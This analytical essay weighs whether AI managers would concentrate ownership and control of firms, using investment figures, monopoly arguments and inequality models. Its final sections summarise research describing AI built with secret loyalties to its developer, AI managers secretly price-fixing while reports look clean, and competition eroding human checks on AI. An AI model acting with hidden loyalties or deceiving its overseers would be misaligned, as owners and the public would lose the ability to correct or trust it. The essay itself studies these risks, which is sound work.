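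The supply of chips also limits how fast the copies could multiply. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a short analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Jason Li, reports that the capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, by a factor of 4.6 in one year. If that rate held for three years, an owner with a constant share of the world's capacity could go from 1,000 copies to about 97,000. No human company could train managers that quickly, but competitors would still have some time to respond.

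Byrnes expects people always to be better than language models at founding and running companies, and is writing about a more powerful kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. If he is right, investors who fund today's language models hoping they will lead to AI founders are backing the wrong technology, though the chips might still be useful.

Everything, Inc. is his argument about incentives, and he also doesn't expect an economy full of AI-run companies. He thinks that either a permanent worldwide ban will stop AI research first or, much more probably, AIs will exterminate humanity or permanently disempower it, and will then have no use for companies as we know them.

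### What investors would pay for a management premium

Investors in a frontier developer would receive only the developer's share of what its AI managers add. The most they should invest is roughly:

justified investment = capture share × management premium × capital managed ÷ required return

As an illustration, suppose AI systems manage $10 trillion of capital and earn an extra 2 percentage points a year, or $200 billion. If developers keep 20% of that, they receive $40 billion a year. Investors who require a 10% return would put in up to $400 billion, because $40 billion is 10% of $400 billion. If developers keep only 2%, the limit falls to $40 billion:

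20% × 2% × $10 trillion ÷ 10% = $400 billion

2% × 2% × $10 trillion ÷ 10% = $40 billion

The AI managers are equally good in both cases, so an investor who learns that they beat human managers still doesn't know whether to buy shares in the developer, in the firms that use its system, or in neither. That depends on the capture share, which depends largely on how hard developers compete.

The formula also assumes the income stays the same forever. If it grew by 5% a year, $40 billion would justify $800 billion of investment. If rivals caught up after five years and the income stopped, it would justify only about $150 billion. An investor therefore has to judge how long the advantage will last as well as how large it is.

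Investors also have to be able to detect the premium, and a few successful firms are weak evidence of one because profits vary so much. Suppose the yearly returns of similar firms have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. By the common standard of two standard errors, an investor would need about 200 AI-run firms and 200 human-run ones to distinguish a 2-point premium from chance in a single year. For a 10-point premium, eight of each would be enough. Investors might also see a premium that doesn't exist, because AI-run firms that fail quietly will get less attention than those that succeed.

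### How long a takeover would take

AI-run firms that earn more than others can also grow by reinvesting their profits. As a second illustration, suppose they start with 1% of all capital, so human-run firms have 99 times as much. Both reinvest everything they earn. If AI-run firms earn 15% a year and the others earn 5%, AI-run firms need about 50 years to reach half of all capital. If they earn 30%, they need about 21 years:

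ln 99 ÷ ln(1.15 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 50 years

ln 99 ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 21 years

These returns imply very large management premiums of 10 and 25 percentage points. With the 2-point premium from the first illustration, AI-run firms would earn 7% and need more than 240 years to take over by reinvesting their profits. A premium can therefore justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in developers but be far too small for AI-run firms to take over this way.

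Outside capital could shorten the wait, because a firm that can borrow or sell shares can expand without saving up first. Suppose AI-run firms earning 15% borrow a dollar at 6% interest for every dollar of their own. They earn 30 cents on the two dollars, pay 6 cents in interest and keep 24 cents. If they reinvest that and continue borrowing in the same proportion, they reach half of all capital in about 28 years instead of 50.

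Owners could also hand existing firms over to AI, which is faster still and requires few new factories or shops. If the owners of 5% of human-run capital did so each year, AI-run firms would control half of all capital in about 13 years, even if they earned no more than human-run firms. Skyfall's plan to buy a company and put an AI in charge is a small example. How quickly AI-run firms gain control may therefore depend more on what owners believe about AI managers than on how much profit those managers have to reinvest.

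Both returns would probably change long before 50 years passed. AI-run firms would use up the best opportunities, lenders might ask for higher interest, and human-run firms would copy what worked.

### Why large pools of capital might earn more

So far a dollar has earned the same return in a small firm as in a large one. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that AI will favour large pools of capital.

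Their argument starts with the economics of information. Copying a useful fact costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and people who discover things struggle to get paid for them. Barriers such as patents, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting insights from complicated material have helped them. AI weakens that last barrier. Once everyone can analyse all public information, most people will fail to profit from it because they lack capital.

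Suppose an AI tells two people that published data show an unmet need for a battery material, and that a plant to make it would cost $500 million. One has savings of $20,000 and the other runs a $50 billion fund. Both have the same information, but only the fund manager can finance the plant.

Vincent and colleagues think AI will show that large pools of capital earn better returns than small ones, which has been an open question. Investors may then find it best to pool as much capital as possible and let a few people or AI agents decide how to use it. Each merger would make the combined pool more powerful than its parts, so there would be no natural stopping point. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", a handful of actors, or even one, would hold financial, informational and market power. They think whoever won the race for this power, human or AI, would have had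 to set aside safety and accountability to do so. As a remedy, they want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies.

This position paper offers no measurements of how returns vary with the size of a pool, and it seems to understate the role of lending. If an AI can convince someone with $20,000 that the plant is a good idea, it may also be able to convince a bank to lend. Large funds also compete with one another. If ten see the same opportunity, they may build so many plants that the material becomes cheap and none earns more than usual. Large pools keep their advantage mainly when they know something others don't, or when a project is too expensive for almost everyone else, as training and running frontier AI may be.

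### Whether investment has waited for proof

Investors are already putting money into AI before anyone has proved that it can manage companies. The businesses in Andon Labs' test were all losing money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Charles Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Ollie Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level of two years ago, and that investors are watching closely to see when the spending will produce returns.

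Much of this spending doesn't go to frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, but thinks most of the world's AI computing power is probably used for something other than frontier AI. The totals are therefore poor evidence for link 3, which is only about frontier AI.

The developers' own revenue is more relevant. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue reached $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. One explanation it considers is that coding agents became good enough in late 2025 to set off a burst of demand. A company that buys a coding agent for its programmers is AI-assisted but still run by people, so such sales don't show that AI can run a firm.

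You and Bye describe a "compute feedback loop", in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes the AI better. This is much like link 3, except that the useful skill so far has mostly been programming. If developers' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider that a reasonable forecast, and they discuss the possibility that growth will slow, as it has in other industries.

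Some lenders also committed money before the revenue arrived. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's November 2025 plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the project and found that much of the financing was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

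In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose could borrow $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders relied on Anthropic's payments to repay the debt, and if Anthropic stopped paying, they could recover some of their money from the chips. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips are sold, also agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, both because Broadcom didn't protect it and because it would be repaid last.

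So lenders were cautious about Anthropic but lent anyway. They needed to believe that Anthropic would pay its rent or that Broadcom would cover the shortfall, and they could believe either without having an opinion about AI chief executives.

Shareholders have taken a larger gamble. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the market briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion. If shareholders require a 10% return, Anthropic would have to earn a constant $200 billion a year to justify that price. If it earned all of that by taking 20% of a 2-point management premium, its systems would have to manage $50 trillion of capital. Shareholders are presumably counting on rapid growth and many other uses of AI.

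Anthropic's investors gained little control in return for their money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, through a share that carries no right to profits. A developer can evidently raise a great deal of capital without giving investors a majority of the votes.

Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but it reported a net loss of $104 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Shawn Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) attributes most of the $80 billion lost in the first half to a non-cash change in the value of notes that convert into shares. Without that and some other non-cash items, Anthropic made $1.62 billion from its operations in those six months.

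Anthropic's commitments are more worrying. Tully reports that it has signed contracts worth $630 billion for computing capacity and can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that, which is about six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If demand for coding agents levels off, Anthropic will need other products that customers value as highly, and AI that manages companies could be one.

OpenAI has attracted money despite much larger operating losses. It lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up about $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s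 Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that this figure hadn't grown in two months and that quarterly results were nearly 20% below the company's projections. Two flat months are too few to show that the boom is ending, but they make it less likely that revenue will keep tripling.

Link 3 therefore looks wrong about timing. Investors have already spent enormous sums because they expect AI to become very profitable, and some of them may already be counting on AI managers. A modest premium might then not raise investment much, and a disappointing one might reduce it. Proof would probably matter more to the firms that might hand over control, since most of them haven't yet done so.

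Money may not be the main constraint on frontier developers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier computing in the near term. Building data centres also requires chips, construction permits and large power connections. If these are scarce, much of any extra investment will go to paying higher prices for them. But The Information has reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips, so any shortage may be easing.

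### What the money buys

Even a developer that gets all the capital it wants may not gain a lasting lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. He says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the computing power involved. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also said on X that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same computing power or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

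A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. That is a small fraction of Anthropic's spending, which was nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

This weakens the case that investment will concentrate control. A rival that knew the same methods could train a comparable model for a few hundred million dollars, which many companies and governments could afford. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries for similar reasons that limits on computing power won't stop the technology from spreading. One reply points out that Kaplan's figure covers only most of the Claude models, so the most powerful ones may have needed more.

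But the rival would have to know the methods, and discovering them is expensive. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, most of which never become products. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress depends on both research labour, whether human or AI, and computing power:

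pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling computing power alone makes progress about 37% faster, and quadrupling it makes progress about 87% faster. Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace. Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, though only part of it goes to research. In this model, a developer with more capital pulls ahead, but by much less than the difference in spending suggests. How long it stays ahead depends on how well it keeps its discoveries secret.

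Developers and their customers also need computing power to run a trained model. A chain with 10,000 AI café managers has to pay to run all of them every day, however cheap the training was. Better algorithms can reduce this cost too, and Byrnes expects future AIs to need far less computing power than today's language models. If each copy needed a tenth as much, Everything, Inc. could run ten times as many founders on its existing chips, and a new competitor could start with a tenth as many chips.

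## The case that competition would spread the gains

If the computing power an AI manager needs keeps falling, more firms will be able to afford one. Some people therefore accept the first three links of the argument but expect customers to get most of the benefit. They doubt that AI-run firms will grow at the expense of others (link 4) or that economic control will become concentrated (link 5).

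### A manager that every bakery can rent

In a town of human-run bakeries, a loaf costs $4.00 to make, including a normal return for the owner, and sells for $4.00. An AI manager would save 60 cents a loaf by wasting less and bargaining harder for flour. The computing it needs would cost 10 cents a loaf, so the net gain would be 50 cents a loaf.

The first bakery to rent this AI manager at cost can keep charging $4.00 and pocket the 50 cents it saves on each loaf. Once its neighbour rents the same manager, either bakery can win customers by charging $3.90, and the other has to follow. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $3.50. At that price, both owners earn a normal return again and customers get the whole gain. A bakery with a human manager now loses 50 cents on every loaf, so it must rent the AI or close.

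In this example, AI-run bakeries have replaced human-run ones, but no owner is richer and the town may have as many bakeries as before. So the first half of link 4 is true, but link 5 is false. An investor who compared the bakeries' returns before and after the change would wrongly conclude that the AI had added nothing.

For competition to spread the gains, the developers of the AI have to compete too. A developer with no rivals could charge almost 60 cents a loaf for its AI. Bread would still cost $4.00, and the developer would keep the gain.

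| Who has the AI manager | Who offers it | Price of a loaf | Who gets the 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bakery so far | Several developers | $4.00 | That bakery |
| Every bakery | Several developers | $3.50 | Customers |
| Every bakery | One developer | $4.00 | The developer |

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, meaning one firm could serve it more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree. They point out that earlier analyses predate cheap Chinese models and a change in how developers train AI.

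In the formal definition, C is the cost of producing a given quantity and Q is everything the market wants. The market is a natural monopoly if splitting Q between two firms always costs more:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q₁ + Q₂ = Q

AI seems to fit, because training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that what matters is the cost of training compared with the size of the market. They cite guesses that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, perhaps $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models for its users, and expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. With those figures, the cost of serving the same customers would be:

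one developer: 1 + 5 = $6 billion

two developers: (1 + 2.5) + (1 + 2.5) = $7 billion

This is still technically a natural monopoly, since the total cost is 6 with one developer and 7 with two. But the second developer adds only a sixth to that cost, and there is plenty of revenue to pay for it. The argument is in effect that the duplicated spending is too small to keep rivals out.

The cost of the final training run probably understates what a rival at the frontier would have to spend. Goldstein and Salib themselves think that the frontier developers' heavy losses come mostly from spending on research and growth. A company that wants to match the best models has to keep up that spending, however cheap the final training run is.

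Goldstein and Salib have a better case for companies that are willing to stay about six months behind the leaders. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million two years later. Spending more also brings diminishing improvements. If ten times the computing power cuts mistakes by 20%, a $1 billion model makes 80 mistakes for every 100 made by a $100 million model. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent just over $5 million training V3, a much better model than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves it out too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

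The other common reason to expect a monopoly is data. A popular model gives its developer more data, which makes the model better and more popular still. Goldstein and Salib think this matters much less now that developers improve models mainly by having them practise on hard problems in virtual environments, where the results depend on how well engineers design the problems. They make an exception for work that is hard to simulate. An AI learning to be an electrician might have to watch real jobs on video and direct a person's hands. Managing a café may be similar, because no simulation can show how the customers on one street will react to a new menu. A developer whose AI already ran thousands of real cafés could then learn things its rivals couldn't.

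The market in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40% of sales to businesses, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 2,770, well into the highly concentrated range. But OpenAI had led the market not long before, and prices have fallen fast. Goldstein and Salib note that in 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September 2026. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that, several years into the boom, nobody has shown durable market power.

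Falling prices don't prove that customers are getting nearly all the gain, though, because costs have fallen too. A commenter on the essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* cites an estimate that Anthropic's gross margin is over 70%, which would make its prices more than three times the cost of serving customers. The bakeries' developers, by contrast, charged only their computing costs. Some of Anthropic's margin pays for research, but three or four developers can evidently compete hard and still charge well above running costs.

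### Who would profit from AGI

A more sweeping argument is that developers would earn very little even from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They already buy similar chips and train on much the same data, so they differ mostly in their software. An AI good enough to do AI research could improve that software. If every developer has such an AI, their systems should all end up about equally good, because there are only so many ways to get more out of the same chip. They would then be selling identical products, and competition would push their profits towards zero. Farmers are in roughly this position, since wheat isn't very profitable even though everyone needs food.

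In one possible future described by Goldstein and Salib, world output grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045, about six times today's. Four AI companies have automated roughly 6% of the economy and take in $10 trillion each, but their profit margins are 1%, like those of American supermarkets, so each earns $100 billion. At a 10% required return, each would be worth $1 trillion. That is less than half of Anthropic's brief stock market valuation in November 2026, so its shareholders clearly expect a different outcome.

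Low profits for developers wouldn't guarantee that ordinary people got the money. As with Byrnes's AI founders, it might go to the owners of land and electricity, or to the owners of unusual data. Bloomberg, for example, makes good margins selling data to hedge funds that compete ruthlessly with one another. Goldstein and Salib accept that a chip maker with market power could take much of the gain, and they call the future they describe plausible, not likely.

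The AGI argument also leaves largely open how long the systems would take to become equally good. A developer that had AGI to itself for even a few months might earn hundreds of billions of dollars, or use the time to gain political or military power that outlasted its technical lead.

### Lower costs for newcomers

Cheap AI managers could also make it easier to start a business. An accountancy practice might spend $200,000 a year on office staff, marketing and administration, and earn $1,000 from each client after paying for the accountants' time. It needs 200 clients to break even, so a town with 1,000 clients has room for five practices. If AI does the same office work for $20,000, a practice can break even with 20 clients and the town has room for 50 practices. With equal shares, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, would fall from 2,000 to 200.

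*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes wider competition as one of two ways the economy could go. If powerful agents become widely available and cheap to run, startups could carry out operations that used to need a large staff. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI may favour smaller players. Both arguments are based on costs, not counts of new firms, so they show only that smaller firms could become viable. The effect would also be weaker where staff are a small part of startup costs, as with a new bakery that needs ovens and a lease.

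### What a lead of 111 days is worth

A firm with the best AI manager keeps its advantage only until rivals can rent one as good. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which AI models run a vending machine business for a year, puts Chinese models about 111 days behind Western ones. The best Western result has improved by $822 a month and the best Chinese result by $1,047, so Chinese models would catch up in October 2027 if both trends continued.

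The 111-day estimate comes from lines fitted to several models, and the gap between the newest ones is larger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with about $7,200 more than the best Chinese model, which equals nearly nine months of progress at the Western rate. Other estimates of the delay are also longer. Goldstein and Salib estimate six months for open models, and Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, estimates 6 to 12 months.

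In a slow market, a 111-day lead is worth little. A bakery that sells a million loaves a year and saves 50 cents on each would make an extra $152,000 before its neighbour caught up. That isn't enough time or money to open many new shops.

An online business can grow much faster. If a better AI manager let it double its customers every month, it would have about 12 or 13 times as many after 111 days. Whether it keeps them depends on how easily they can leave. People may drop a shopping app as soon as a cheaper one appears, but they are much less likely to leave a marketplace that has all the sellers. So a short lead is most valuable to a business that can gain customers quickly and is hard for them to leave.

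In some markets, such as trading, a firm can make a lot of money without keeping any customers. Abramovitch puts the net trading revenue of the world's trading firms at about $200 billion a year. An AI that took a tenth of that for 111 days would earn about $6 billion. AI developers also depend on short leads. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), says they earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

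The leader may also stay 111 days ahead as each new model comes out. If better AI managers cut the cost of a loaf by 10 cents a year, that lead is worth 3 cents a loaf, and hardly anyone will change bakeries for 3 cents. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would be worth 30 cents, so rivals could fall further behind in price even if they stayed 111 days behind.

### When equal access leads to unequal shares

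Even firms with identical AI managers won't do equally well, because business involves luck. Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5 five times in its simulation and reported an average final balance of $11,182, plus or minus $2,094. In a real economy, the lucky firms could reinvest their profits, enter the best markets first and buy their rivals. If copying AI managers removed the usual limits on a firm's size, the firm that grew fastest early on could come to own nearly everything.

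Luck alone can make equal firms very unequal without giving any one of them a large share of capital. In a simple model, 1,024 equal firms go through ten rounds, and in each round every firm has an even chance of doubling its capital or staying the same size. On average, one firm will double every time and finish 1,024 times as large as a firm that never did. The luckiest 17% of firms will own about 56% of all the capital, but the largest will own less than 2%.

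So luck alone produces a lot of inequality, but it doesn't produce a handful of owners unless being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. That may well be true in making advanced chips, where a newcomer needs enormous sums and years of know-how. It is much less true of cafés, because a lucky chain can't stop someone from opening a competing café across the street. Investors can also protect themselves against bad luck by owning a small part of every firm, although that doesn't help people who have no savings.

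Companies may not have equal access to AI managers. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between access to a model and access to an agent that works. A model becomes a useful manager only after someone connects it to the company's bank, suppliers and records, and the companies that control those connections can charge for them or refuse to provide them. Even an open-weight model is useful only to someone with the computers and engineers to run it. Users' skills also matter, and the paper cites a field experiment in Kenya that found AI had uneven effects on entrepreneurs' performance. Large firms may also have years of customer data that newcomers can't rent.

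Some of these obstacles will probably shrink. People can increasingly give agents instructions in ordinary language, and a good enough AI manager could do most of its own setup. Large companies' existing customers and private data are harder to overcome, but they were advantages before AI too. They would increase concentration only if AI made them more valuable, for example if a chain's agents kept learning from records that a single café didn't have.

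Richer users can also run more and better agents. Sharp and colleagues call the resulting gaps in power and outcomes "agentic inequality", and divide its causes into availability (whether someone can use an agent at all), quality and quantity. They think AI agents differ from earlier technology because one person can direct thousands of them and the agents will bargain and compete with each other directly.

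How much it helps to run more agents depends on the task. If a company asks many agents for a business plan and uses the best one, each extra agent adds less than the one before. If the plans' values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100,000, the best of 10 plans beats the average by about $154,000, and the best of 1,000 beats it by about $324,000. Using a hundred times as many agents therefore only roughly doubles the gain, even if the agents think independently. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that very similar agents produce overlapping work, so returns may diminish steeply. But several cheap, varied agents can sometimes beat a single better one.

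A small advantage matters much more in a direct contest. If two companies bid for the same site or sue each other, the one with the slightly better plan may get everything. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have basic agents, and inequality to continue in the most valuable uses. A basic agent would be good enough to keep a neighbourhood bakery in business, but perhaps not to win it a lawsuit against a chain.

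### Developers that compete with their customers

All of this assumes that developers will rent out their best AI managers. Abramovitch expects them to keep their best models and build "companies within the company". He argues that developers can't cut costs much without falling behind, that they will lose customers if they raise prices, and that using the AI themselves would be more profitable than renting it out. His main examples of such uses are trading and drug development.

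In trading, he says, the total value of an advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm could earn $10 billion from an AI trader, two firms would earn $5 billion between them, or $2.5 billion each. A developer that trades for itself would therefore earn less if it rented the same AI to one competitor. Even if it charged the competitor all $2.5 billion of those earnings, it would make $5 billion instead of $10 billion.

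Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* reaches a similar conclusion based on the state of the market. A developer with a long lead does best by selling access to its model at a high price. A developer with a narrow lead, like OpenAI or Anthropic, may do better to keep the model and sell products that competitors can't yet build. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has rejected the idea, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

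AI developers have already begun to compete with their customers, mostly in software. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Design, which some people saw as a direct rival to its partner Figma's products. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, later said that Anthropic had not always been candid with his company, according to 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026). 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* reports that the design company Canva is in a similar position, and that some investors have warned software developers that Anthropic may keep its best technology for its own products. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product, and Brookings reports that in January 2026 Anthropic blocked Elon Musk's company xAI from using Claude.

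None of these cases shows a developer holding back an AI manager to run shops or factories itself. Developers can also restrict a model for other reasons. 龙 reports that Anthropic weakened its Fable model at cybersecurity tasks for safety, but notes that developers needn't weaken the models they use in their own products.

Customers also have ways to protect themselves. Some startup founders reacted to Anthropic's new products by moving to cheaper models, 凤凰网科技 reports, and the legal AI company Harvey and the coding company Cursor have started training their own. Brookings thinks that cutting off a customer may not work while several developers offer equally good models and Chinese ones are freely available. The developers would also lose billions of dollars in revenue from selling access. The law protects customers less. 龙 expects a broad antitrust investigation if Anthropic shuts out its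 competitors, but Brookings says that American law doesn't necessarily forbid even a monopolist from refusing to sell to a rival. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls for banning developers from using price, speed or quality of service to hold back competitors.

One commenter on Abramovitch's essay asks why the owners of shopping centres lease space to shops when they could run the shops themselves. The usual answer is that landlords don't know how to run shops. A developer whose AI can manage any business doesn't have that problem, so the comparison gives less reason to expect that it would lease its AI to other companies instead of competing with them. Another commenter doubts that software executives could run a drug company, but that objection also weakens as the AI takes over more of the management.

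A better reason for developers to rent out the AI is that most businesses don't compete with each other. A café in Leeds loses nothing when a café in Lyon gets the same AI manager, so a developer could rent it to both at full price without buying either café. The developer would also need its chips for the most profitable uses, which probably don't include running cafés. Developers therefore have the most reason to keep their best AI managers for themselves in fields like trading, where one firm's gain is another's loss and physical assets matter little. They have the least reason to do so in the many local businesses where customers would benefit from competition like that between the bakeries.

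## Whether the owners of AI-run firms would control them

A developer that keeps its best AI managers for its own businesses gains little if it can't control them, and the same is true of a café chain that rents one. People who expect AI to concentrate control disagree about who would end up with that control. 80,000 Hours fears that it would go to a small group of people, because owners would no longer depend on workers and managers who can refuse an order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would eventually lose control entirely, because competition would push owners to stop checking what their AI systems do.

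### Owners who no longer need anyone's consent

Large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Even a company's sole owner can't stop the staff from resigning, striking or calling a journalist, so the owner has to convince them that a plan is at least acceptable. An owner with an AI workforce wouldn't have to do this, unless the developer had trained the AI to refuse some orders.

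Suppose an executive wants to hide a dangerous fault in a product. If 20 employees have to know about it and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is about 36%. If AI does most of the work and only two people have to know, that chance rises to about 90%.

20 employees: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

2 employees: 0.95² ≈ 0.90

80,000 Hours argues that economic power of this kind could turn into political power. Governments benefit from looking after their citizens, because healthier and happier people work better and pay more tax. If AI replaced most workers and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have more reason to please the companies. Those companies could also pay for lobbying tailored to each member of Congress, and the AI advisers that voters and officials relied on might be biased towards whoever built them. In the most extreme case, a small group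 that controlled military AI could stage a coup without soldiers' help.

A fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how this could happen without much drama. By 2032, AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue, and a council of officials and AI executives directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes blocking a merger between two developers, Apex and Paradox, that would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if he blocks the merger, and he quietly drops the proposal. Apex holds only three of the council's nine seats, but the council's AI systems all run on its technology and subtly favour it.

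The claim about consent depends only on AI systems being able to do the work and follow orders. The political steps also require voters, courts and rival companies not to react while most of them are losing out. 80,000 Hours calls its economic routes to political power "quite speculative" and notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

The few people in control might not own the AI-run firms. 80,000 Hours worries that a developer could give its AI a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to work normally while serving someone else. If a café chain rented such an AI as its manager, the AI might always choose the developer's payment system, for reasons that looked good. The chain's owner would still have the residual control rights but might never learn of a reason to use them.

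### How competition could wear down oversight

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people reasonably well mainly because it depends on their work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. They also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes and boycotts. If AI did the work, strikes would lose their force and most people would have less to spend.

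Owners could lose control of AI-run firms without anyone wanting that to happen. Suppose an AI makes 2,000 purchasing decisions a day for a wholesaler, and a person can check 100 of them. Checking them all takes 20 people at $80,000 a year each, or $1.6 million a year in total. If the mistakes they catch would have cost $1 million a year, the wholesaler saves $600,000 a year by dropping the checks. If a better AI makes half as many mistakes, dropping the checks saves $1.1 million a year. A wholesaler that keeps its checks may go out of business because rivals that dropped theirs can charge less.

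Other pressures work in the same direction. Employers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for human workers, but few such rules apply to AI. Firms and workers also have less reason to invest in human skills that they expect AI to replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it would leave fewer people able to check the AI's decisions later.

In the milder version of the forecast, people stay rich through shares or government payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Output could grow quickly in both cases, so no one could tell from growth figures that either was happening.

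The wholesaler could keep some of its checks, though. One person could check a random 100 decisions a day for $80,000 a year and would probably notice if the AI kept making the same mistake. A second AI could check the rest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely. They offer reasoning but no measurements from firms, and their argument seems more convincing for a trading company than for a gift shop.

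Competition also punishes an AI manager that wastes money, which protects the owners' profits but not their control. If the wholesaler's AI raised profits by secretly fixing prices with competitors, the accounts would look excellent, and the owners might not find out about the price-fixing until a prosecutor contacted them.

Both fears could come true, one after the other. A few people might direct AI-run firms closely at first and then be unable to keep up. How soon that happened would depend partly on whether the AI reliably did what they wanted. 80,000 Hours notes that people who doubted this would be less willing to use AI to seize power, since it might turn on them. But Kulveit and colleagues think making each AI system obedient wouldn't be enough to keep people in control, because each firm would still have reason to hand more decisions to AI than people as a whole would choose.

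### What an AI-advised chief executive tells the board

Oversight could weaken long before an AI runs the firm. Outside shareholders already know roughly nothing about what happens inside a company, as Patel remarks, so they rely on the board, which relies on what the chief executive tells it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025, revised August 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how AI could affect this arrangement.

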